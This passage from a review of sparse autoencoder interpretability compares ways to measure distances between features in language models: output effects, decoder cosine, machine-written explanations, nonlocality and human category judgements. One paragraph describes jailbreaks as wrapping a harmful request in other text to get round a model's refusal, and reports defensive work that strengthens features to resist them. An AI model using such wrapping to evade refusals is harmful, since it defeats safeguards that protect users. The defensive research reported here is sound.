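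Hoang and colleagues compared two kinds of feature. Value-like features carry fixed information, such as which country a city is in. The researchers searched for features that could change the model's answer about a city's country without changing its other answers about the city. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. The researchers selected features that were active in at least 90% of the examples for one of four tasks: copying from random word sequences, looking up labels, applying rules about invented words, and translating. Translation is a mixed case because it also draws on the model's knowledge of words.

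| Features | Number tested | One consistent direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 1,078 (14.0%) |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 424 (36.3%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE (a variant of TopK) | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 3 (1.3%) |

Only 25 of 10,632 value-like features and 3 of 239 pointer-like features had consistent effects in a single direction. The weaker patterns were much more common among value-like features than among pointer-like ones. Most of the other features had either diffuse effects or effects that fitted none of the patterns.

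The pointer-like features matter for the task, but which token they make more likely depends on the prompt. In the TopK SAE, removing all nine features selected for label lookup cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

The contrast between the two kinds is partly a result of the tasks, because a copying task with a different answer in each prompt will produce different changes in the logits. The value-like group is also broad. In the ReLU SAE, the initial selection contained 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary, and they probably don't all represent countries. The results come from one layer of one model and may not hold elsewhere.

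### A single effect distance for two features

If a feature's effect changes with the context, so can its distance from another feature. Suppose removing one feature has the same effect as removing another in half of their shared contexts, but the two effects are at right angles in the other half. If all the effects are the same size, the features' output-effect similarity is 0.5. A pair whose effects are always 60 degrees apart also scores 0.5, even though only the first pair could be interchangeable for one kind of text.

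An unstable effect is less of a problem when two features are active at the same positions. Suppose a copying feature is active in 100 contexts, each with a different word to copy, and removing it lowers that word's score by 1 and changes no other score. Its effects in different contexts are at right angles to one another, so $C$ is 0. A second feature with the same effects in the same contexts would still have an output-effect similarity of 1 with the first, because the formula compares the two features' effects one position at a time.

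Now suppose the second feature copies 100 other words in 100 other contexts. The features are never active together, so their output-effect similarity is 0. The cosine between their average effects is also 0, because the effects involve different words. Each average is only a tenth as long as a single effect. Neither comparison would reveal that both features copy words.

Features such as Monday and Tuesday may never be active at the same token, so researchers who want an effect distance between them must also decide how to compare their effects. They could compare average effects, but Hoang and colleagues' results suggest that few features have an effect stable enough for the average to be representative. They could also add each feature's direction to the same hidden states and compare the results, but this would measure what the features do in places where at least one of them is normally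 inactive.

### Reading effects from the weights

Another option is to estimate effects without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, take a feature's decoder direction $d_j$ and pass it straight to the model's last step, skipping the layers in between:

$$\ell_j = N(d_j)\, W_U$$

Here $N$ is the model's final normalisation, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits. The result is a list of scores showing which tokens the feature would make more likely if it acted directly on the output. The cosine between two features' lists would give a distance that doesn't require them to be active together, although Liu and Deng did not use the lists this way.

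They used them to identify features that promote a coherent group of tokens, which they call semantic. A feature has to meet three criteria:

- Its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings.
- The model's vectors for these ten tokens have high cosines with one another.
- Its influence is concentrated on a few of its top 100 tokens instead of being spread evenly among them.

On average across layers, 24.01% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.62% in Gemma 2 9B met all three criteria. The share was highest in the early and late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from almost zero in the first layers to more than 50% in the last.

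These rates depend on where Liu and Deng set the thresholds. For each criterion, they used the median value at a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features meet each one. If the criteria were independent, 12.5% of them would meet all three, and if the criteria always agreed, 50% would. The averages therefore aren't evidence that a quarter of features have a clear meaning. The pattern across layers is more reliable, since it changed little when Liu and Deng moved the thresholds.

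The criteria also favour spelling over meaning. One feature that met all three criteria promotes "Ex", "ex", "EXC" and "exh", which share letters but not a meaning. A feature that promotes "big", "large" and "huge" could fail because the words look different.

Liu and Deng confirmed that the lists predict real effects by removing semantic features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and measuring the change in the logit of each feature's top token. Depending on the layer, the median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features active at the same position. They used the prompt that activated each semantic feature most strongly, so typical effects are probably smaller.

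*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports a similar test on 2,872 features whose decoder directions are close to the vector for a single token. Removing the feature lowered that token's logit in 88.3% of cases, and the logit changed by more than 0.1 in 69.7%. In the other 11.7%, removal did not lower the logit, even though the feature's direction was close to the token's vector.

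Token lists leave out a feature's effects through the layers between it and the output. For example, a feature can change which earlier positions the next layer's attention heads draw information from. Liu and Deng looked for such features by multiplying decoder directions by the weights that attention heads use to compute queries and keys. They then removed the features they predicted would focus a head's attention on a few targets. The median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of removing a comparable feature, depending on the layer and model. In the Gemma models, features that failed the three criteria tended to be more involved in attention than those that met them. Two features could therefore have very different token lists and still direct attention in the same way, so a distance computed from the lists would be least reliable for features that act mainly through attention.

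## Comparison with written explanations and human judgement

The most direct test of a distance between features is to describe each feature in words and check whether nearby features have similar descriptions. A language model usually writes these descriptions, which researchers call explanations. Suvorikova and colleagues mention having similar explanations as another kind of similarity but leave it out of their formal comparison. Agreement between explanations is a good test only if the explanations are accurate and aren't based on the same evidence as the distance.

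### How researchers write and score explanations

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard method for writing and scoring explanations of features. A language model called the explainer reads passages on which a feature is strongly active and writes a short explanation, such as "mentions of the name Robert". A judge, also a language model, then uses the explanation to predict how active the feature is on other passages. The explanation scores well if the predictions match the real activations.

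More recently, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained an explainer model to describe a feature from its decoder direction without reading any passages. They add the direction to the explainer's own hidden state at a placeholder in the prompt, and the explainer then writes the explanation. They first trained it to imitate explanations from Neuronpedia, a platform that publishes them for SAE features. They then had it propose several explanations for each feature, asked another model to write texts that fit each one, and trained the explainer to prefer the explanations whose texts activated the feature most.

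Scores depend on which passages the judge sees. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would miss both about 90% of the time. The explanation "Socrates" would then get a perfect score, because the judge would correctly predict that the feature is inactive on every token in the sample.

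The paper's alternative asks the judge to rank three passages by how strongly the feature activates on them, with one passage each for low, medium and high activation. The researchers tested this on 80 artificial features, each with a correct explanation and one that swapped medium and high activation. The ranking method scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, compared with 67 when the judge predicted activation on a fixed scale and at most 22 when it judged only whether the feature was active.

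### How accurate the explanations are

Explanations contain information about when features are active, but they are far from complete. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* applied the ranking test to more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. The judge put all three passages in the right order 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to total activation, and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would give 17%. Some of the wrong orders may be due to the judge's errors rather than poor explanations.

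He and colleagues used a harder test, in which a language model writes new texts from the explanation alone and the researchers check whether the texts activate the feature. They tested two layers in each of three language models. Neuronpedia's default explanations, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, scored between 16% and 38%. Explanations by the stronger models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 19% and 56%, and those by the trained explainer scored between 27% and 58%.

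Many explanations fail because they are vague. One feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on code in the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia's explanation was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and the text written from it was about an HTML button, which didn't activate the feature. The trained explainer named Dart and several of its libraries, and the text written from that explanation activated the feature strongly. However, explanations that are too narrow can also do well on this test, because a text that mentions the right library will activate the feature even if the feature also responds to much else.

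Vague explanations make different features look alike. If every feature for a programming language had the explanation "coding syntax", the distance between any two of their explanations would be zero. A measure that correctly separated a Dart feature from an HTML feature would then seem inaccurate.

Explanations also mostly describe what activates a feature, not what effect the feature has. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that describes each separately. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable. Hoang and colleagues likewise warn that features with clear descriptions of their activating text may have weak or unexpected effects.

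The scores from He and colleagues fit this pattern. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the default explanations with explanations from GPT-5 or Claude raised the score for generated texts by 18 to 22 percentage points. The score for how well the explanation reflects the feature's effect on the output rose by only 1 to 7 points. Similar explanations are therefore better evidence that two features respond to similar text than that the features have similar effects.

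An explanation may name the wrong cause even when it only describes a feature's inputs. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that the image patch where a feature is most active often merely co-occurs with the cause, because attention mixes information from the whole image. They traced which patches drive each activation and found, for example, that a feature for roaring faces needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Someone who looked only at the most active patches might have called it a feature for open mouths.

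### Decoder cosine and explanation similarity over many pairs

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* includes the largest comparison of this kind, with 95,206 pairs of features from 136 SAEs on five families of language models. For each feature, the researchers collected the passages around its strongest activations, in windows of 8 to 64 tokens, and had a language model write an explanation. They used the Sentence-BERT model to represent the meaning of each explanation as a vector of 384 numbers. For each pair of features, they compared the cosine between the explanation vectors with the cosine between the decoder directions.

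The rank correlation over all pairs was 0.42, as mentioned earlier. It was positive in 96% of the SAEs when each was analysed separately, so the result doesn't come from a few unusual SAEs. The average similarity of explanations also rose steadily with the decoder cosine.

An average can rise steadily even if individual pairs vary widely. If both kinds of similarity followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.42 would mean that, out of two pairs of features, the one with the higher decoder cosine also had the more similar explanations about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of this size is useful for ranking thousands of pairs but too weak to settle whether two particular features are close in meaning.

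The true correlation between decoder cosine and similarity in meaning could be higher than 0.42, because vague or wrong explanations add noise. For example, if explanation similarity had a correlation of 0.6 with the real similarity between features, and its errors were unrelated to the decoder cosine, the true correlation would be 0.42/0.6 = 0.7.

The link with similarity in the strict sense could also be weaker. Sentence-BERT would probably give "judges" and "courts" similar vectors even though they mean different things, so the test can't separate similarity from relatedness.

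The choice of pairs matters too. Each of the 136 SAEs contributed about 700 pairs on average, while a dictionary of 4,096 features has more than 8 million possible pairs. The researchers also used only pairs with "sufficiently distinct" decoder directions. This filter may leave out near-duplicates, the pairs that matter most when using decoder cosine to find redundant features.

No study seems to have asked people to rate how far apart many pairs of features are in meaning. Cao and colleagues had volunteers compare arithmetic grids, but the volunteers judged only whether proposed matches were valid. Bykov and colleagues compared distances with WordNet, but for classes that already had names, which most features lack.

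### Features with similar descriptions can use context differently

Two features can have the same explanation and still depend on different amounts of text. One might be active on the word "beautiful" and the other on any description of a beautiful scene. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes a way to measure this difference.

Their measure, feature nonlocality, is the entropy of the influence that each token in a passage has on a feature's activation. Let $h$ be the feature's activation at the last token of a passage, and let $u_t$ be the vector with which the model first represents token $t$. The influence of token $t$ depends on how much a small change in $u_t$ would change $h$:

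$$J_t = \left\|\frac{\partial h}{\partial u_t}\right\|^2, \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_s J_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Dividing each influence by the total gives shares $p_t$ that add up to 1, and $H$ measures how widely the influence is spread across the tokens. $H$ is 0 bits if a single token has all the influence and 5 bits if 32 tokens share it equally. The maximum is 7 bits for a passage of 128 tokens, the length that Lin and colleagues mostly used. They averaged $H$ over the 32 passages on which a feature was most active.

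A feature for the name Robert in Gemma 2 2B had a nonlocality of 0.98 bits, as if two tokens shared the influence equally. A feature for expressions of uncertainty had 5.09 bits, equivalent to about 34 tokens sharing it equally.

Nonlocality correlates moderately with other signs that a feature represents more than particular words. Lin and colleagues tested 100 features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. When they inserted the words that usually activated each feature into unrelated passages, the features that became most active tended to have lower nonlocality (correlations of −0.39 to −0.46). Features with higher nonlocality were also somewhat more likely to stay active when a passage was paraphrased (correlation of 0.27).

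A feature's activating passages can be misleading. An earlier study had selected 25 features to defend a model against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in other text to get around the model's refusal. It chose the features whose activations on the request changed most when the wrapping was added. Lin and colleagues repeated the selection and found that 21 of the 25 had zero nonlocality, because they were active almost only at the first token of an unwrapped request. Strengthening these 21 raised the rate of successful defence from 51% to 91%, while strengthening the other four had almost no effect. An explainer given only the activating passages might have written "harmful requests" for features that mark the beginning of a text.

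In their supplement, Lin and colleagues directly compare decoder cosine with explanation similarity. They chose six features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that covered the range of nonlocality. For each, they found the ten nearest features by decoder cosine and the ten with the most similar explanations, as measured by a text-embedding model. The table lists the nonlocality, in bits, of the three nearest neighbours for five of the six features.

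| Feature and its nonlocality | Nearest by decoder cosine | Nearest by explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality or suitability, 1.50 | 1.55, 1.40, 1.53 | 3.93, 4.07, 4.52 |
| The name Robert, 0.98 | 1.81, 1.00, 1.50 | 1.00, 4.76, 3.62 |
| Order of events in time, 3.01 | 3.54, 2.71, 3.42 | 3.87, 4.33, 3.86 |
| Relative clauses, 3.11 | 3.46, 2.15, 4.22 | 4.59, 4.28, 4.29 |
| Conditions and uncertainty, 5.09 | 5.30, 5.41, 3.58 | 3.20, 3.36, 1.44 |

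Over these rows, the decoder neighbours differed from the original feature in nonlocality by 0.48 bits on average, compared with 1.91 bits for the explanation neighbours. The features with similar directions therefore depended on similar amounts of text, while those with similar explanations often did not.

The decoder neighbours of a feature were sometimes hard to relate to it in meaning. The three nearest to the first "Robert" feature were for smoking and its effects on health, the name Robert again, and the word "once". The sixth feature, for competition and achievements, had neighbours for structured data, vehicle crashes and levels of substances in blood serum. But the feature for quality had clearly related neighbours, for approval, improvement and "best" or "optimal".

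Six features are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the comparison has no baseline of randomly chosen features. Thirteen of the fifteen explanation neighbours in the table have a nonlocality between 3 and 5 bits, whatever the nonlocality of the original feature. This is roughly what we would expect if the explanations contained no information about nonlocality.

The odd neighbours also have several possible causes. The smoking and "Robert" features may share a direction for a reason unrelated to their subjects, or one of the explanations may be wrong. The nearest neighbour may also not be very near, but the list omits the cosines, so we can't check. The explanations were too vague to tell all features apart. Two of the three features nearest to "Robert" had the same explanation, "references to specific individuals or names", although their nonlocality differed, at 4.76 and 3.62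 bits.

These examples are consistent with the correlation of 0.42, which leaves room for many exceptions. They also point to a difference in meaning that neither decoder cosine nor explanation similarity measures on its own. The same short explanation may fit both a feature that recognises a word and one that recognises the same idea across several sentences, but most people would hesitate to say that the two features have the same meaning.

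### Sets of active features and human categories

Human judgements are available for words, so one can also test features indirectly by checking whether words that people consider similar activate the same features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, did this with data from classic psychology experiments in which people rated how typical members of a category are. For example, people rated a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin.

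Bolik and colleagues put each word into the sentence "This is a ..." and recorded which SAE features were active on it. They measured the similarity between two words as the Jaccard similarity of their sets of active features, which here counts shared features instead of shared tokens. They then grouped the words by this similarity and compared the groups with the human categories. Most of their main results come from the small language model Gemma 3 270M, but they also tested models with up to 27 billion parameters.

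The groups broadly followed the human categories, but their best result was slightly worse than the best from the ordinary cosine between the model's embeddings. Within categories, the overlap of active SAE features had almost no correlation with human ratings of typicality. The cosine between embeddings also failed to reproduce these ratings. The overlap agreed more with the model's cosines than with human judgements.

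In their second experiment, Bolik and colleagues made small, controlled changes to meaning by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns. Depending on the layer and the number of adjectives, typically 20% to 60% of the features that were active on the noun alone were no longer active on it once adjectives were added, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel.

Such losses greatly reduce the overlap. If 100 features are active on "shovel", and adding "yellow" switches off 40 of them and switches on 40 others, the Jaccard similarity is 60/140, or 0.43.

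An SAE doesn't have to behave this way. In a toy model with known, nearly perpendicular features, wide enough SAEs mostly kept the features of each part when two parts were combined. A TopK SAE can't keep them all, because any new active feature must displace another, but the main experiments used a type of SAE without this limit. Feature absorption may also be a cause, but the losses were similar in SAEs designed to reduce it, so it probably isn't the main one.

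Some of the lost features may still be useful to the model, because in the middle layers about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. No one rated how much each adjective changed the meaning. The results were judged against the intuition that a compatible adjective should leave the noun's features in place.

These experiments use features to measure distances between inputs, so they give only indirect evidence about distances between the features themselves. Jaccard similarity treats any two different features as equally far apart. If "hawk" activates a feature for hawks and "eagle" activates one for eagles, the two features add nothing to the overlap, however close they are in meaning. The poor agreement with human judgement could therefore come from ignoring the distances between features rather than from any fault in those distances.

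A better test would give partial credit for features that are close but not identical. For example, researchers could match the features active on "hawk" with those active on "eagle" and weight each match by its decoder cosine. If the resulting score agreed with human ratings better than both plain overlap and the same calculation with shuffled cosines, that would be evidence that the decoder cosine reflects something about meaning.

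### Circular tests and how to avoid them

A test is circular if the explanation, the judge and the distance all depend on the same passages. Suppose one feature is active on opening brackets and another on years, and both are most active in academic citations. An explainer that reads each feature's top passages may write "academic citations" for both. A distance computed from those passages will be small, and a judge will confirm that the two explanations match. The results agree because the passages are alike, even though the features respond to different parts of them.

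Shared errors of this kind can produce a high correlation by themselves. Suppose explanation similarity is the sum of real similarity in meaning and accidental similarity between the chosen passages, and that the two are independent with equal variance. A distance that reflects only the accidental part contains no information about meaning, but its correlation with explanation similarity is still $1/\sqrt{2}$ in magnitude, or about 0.71.

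The problem is most serious for input-based distances, as with the captions that Cao and colleagues used to judge optimal-transport matches. The decoder cosine doesn't use any passages, so the correlation of 0.42 isn't circular in this way. It would be circular if the explanations came from a model like that of He and colleagues, which reads the decoder direction. Two features with nearly the same direction would then give the explainer nearly the same input, so similar explanations would be unsurprising.

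A better design would use one collection of text to compute the distance and another to write the explanations, with passages from the feature's whole range of activation and not just the top. Researchers could then check each explanation on a third collection, including passages that contain the feature's usual words in an unrelated context. They should report features whose explanations fail this check separately, since leaving them out would bias the results towards features that are easy to describe.

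The pairs should cover the full range of distances, not just nearest neighbours. They should also include pairs on which the measures disagree, such as features that are never active together but have similar explanations.

People, rather than the model that wrote the explanations, should then rate the pairs without knowing the distance. They would need separate scales for similarity and relatedness, with instructions as clear as those for SimLex-999. Researchers could test how much the explanations limit the result by writing two for each feature, from separate sets of passages, and having people rate both versions. If the two sets of ratings agreed poorly, no distance could be expected to agree well with either. Lin and colleagues did something similar for nonlocality, splitting each feature's passages in half to see how closely nonlocality rankings could agree between collections of text.

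Such a study wouldn't have to be very large. With 400 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.42 would run from about 0.34 to 0.50. Pairs that share a feature aren't independent, so it would be better to use each feature only once. That would take 800 features, but fewer ratings than Hill and colleagues collected for their 999 pairs of words.
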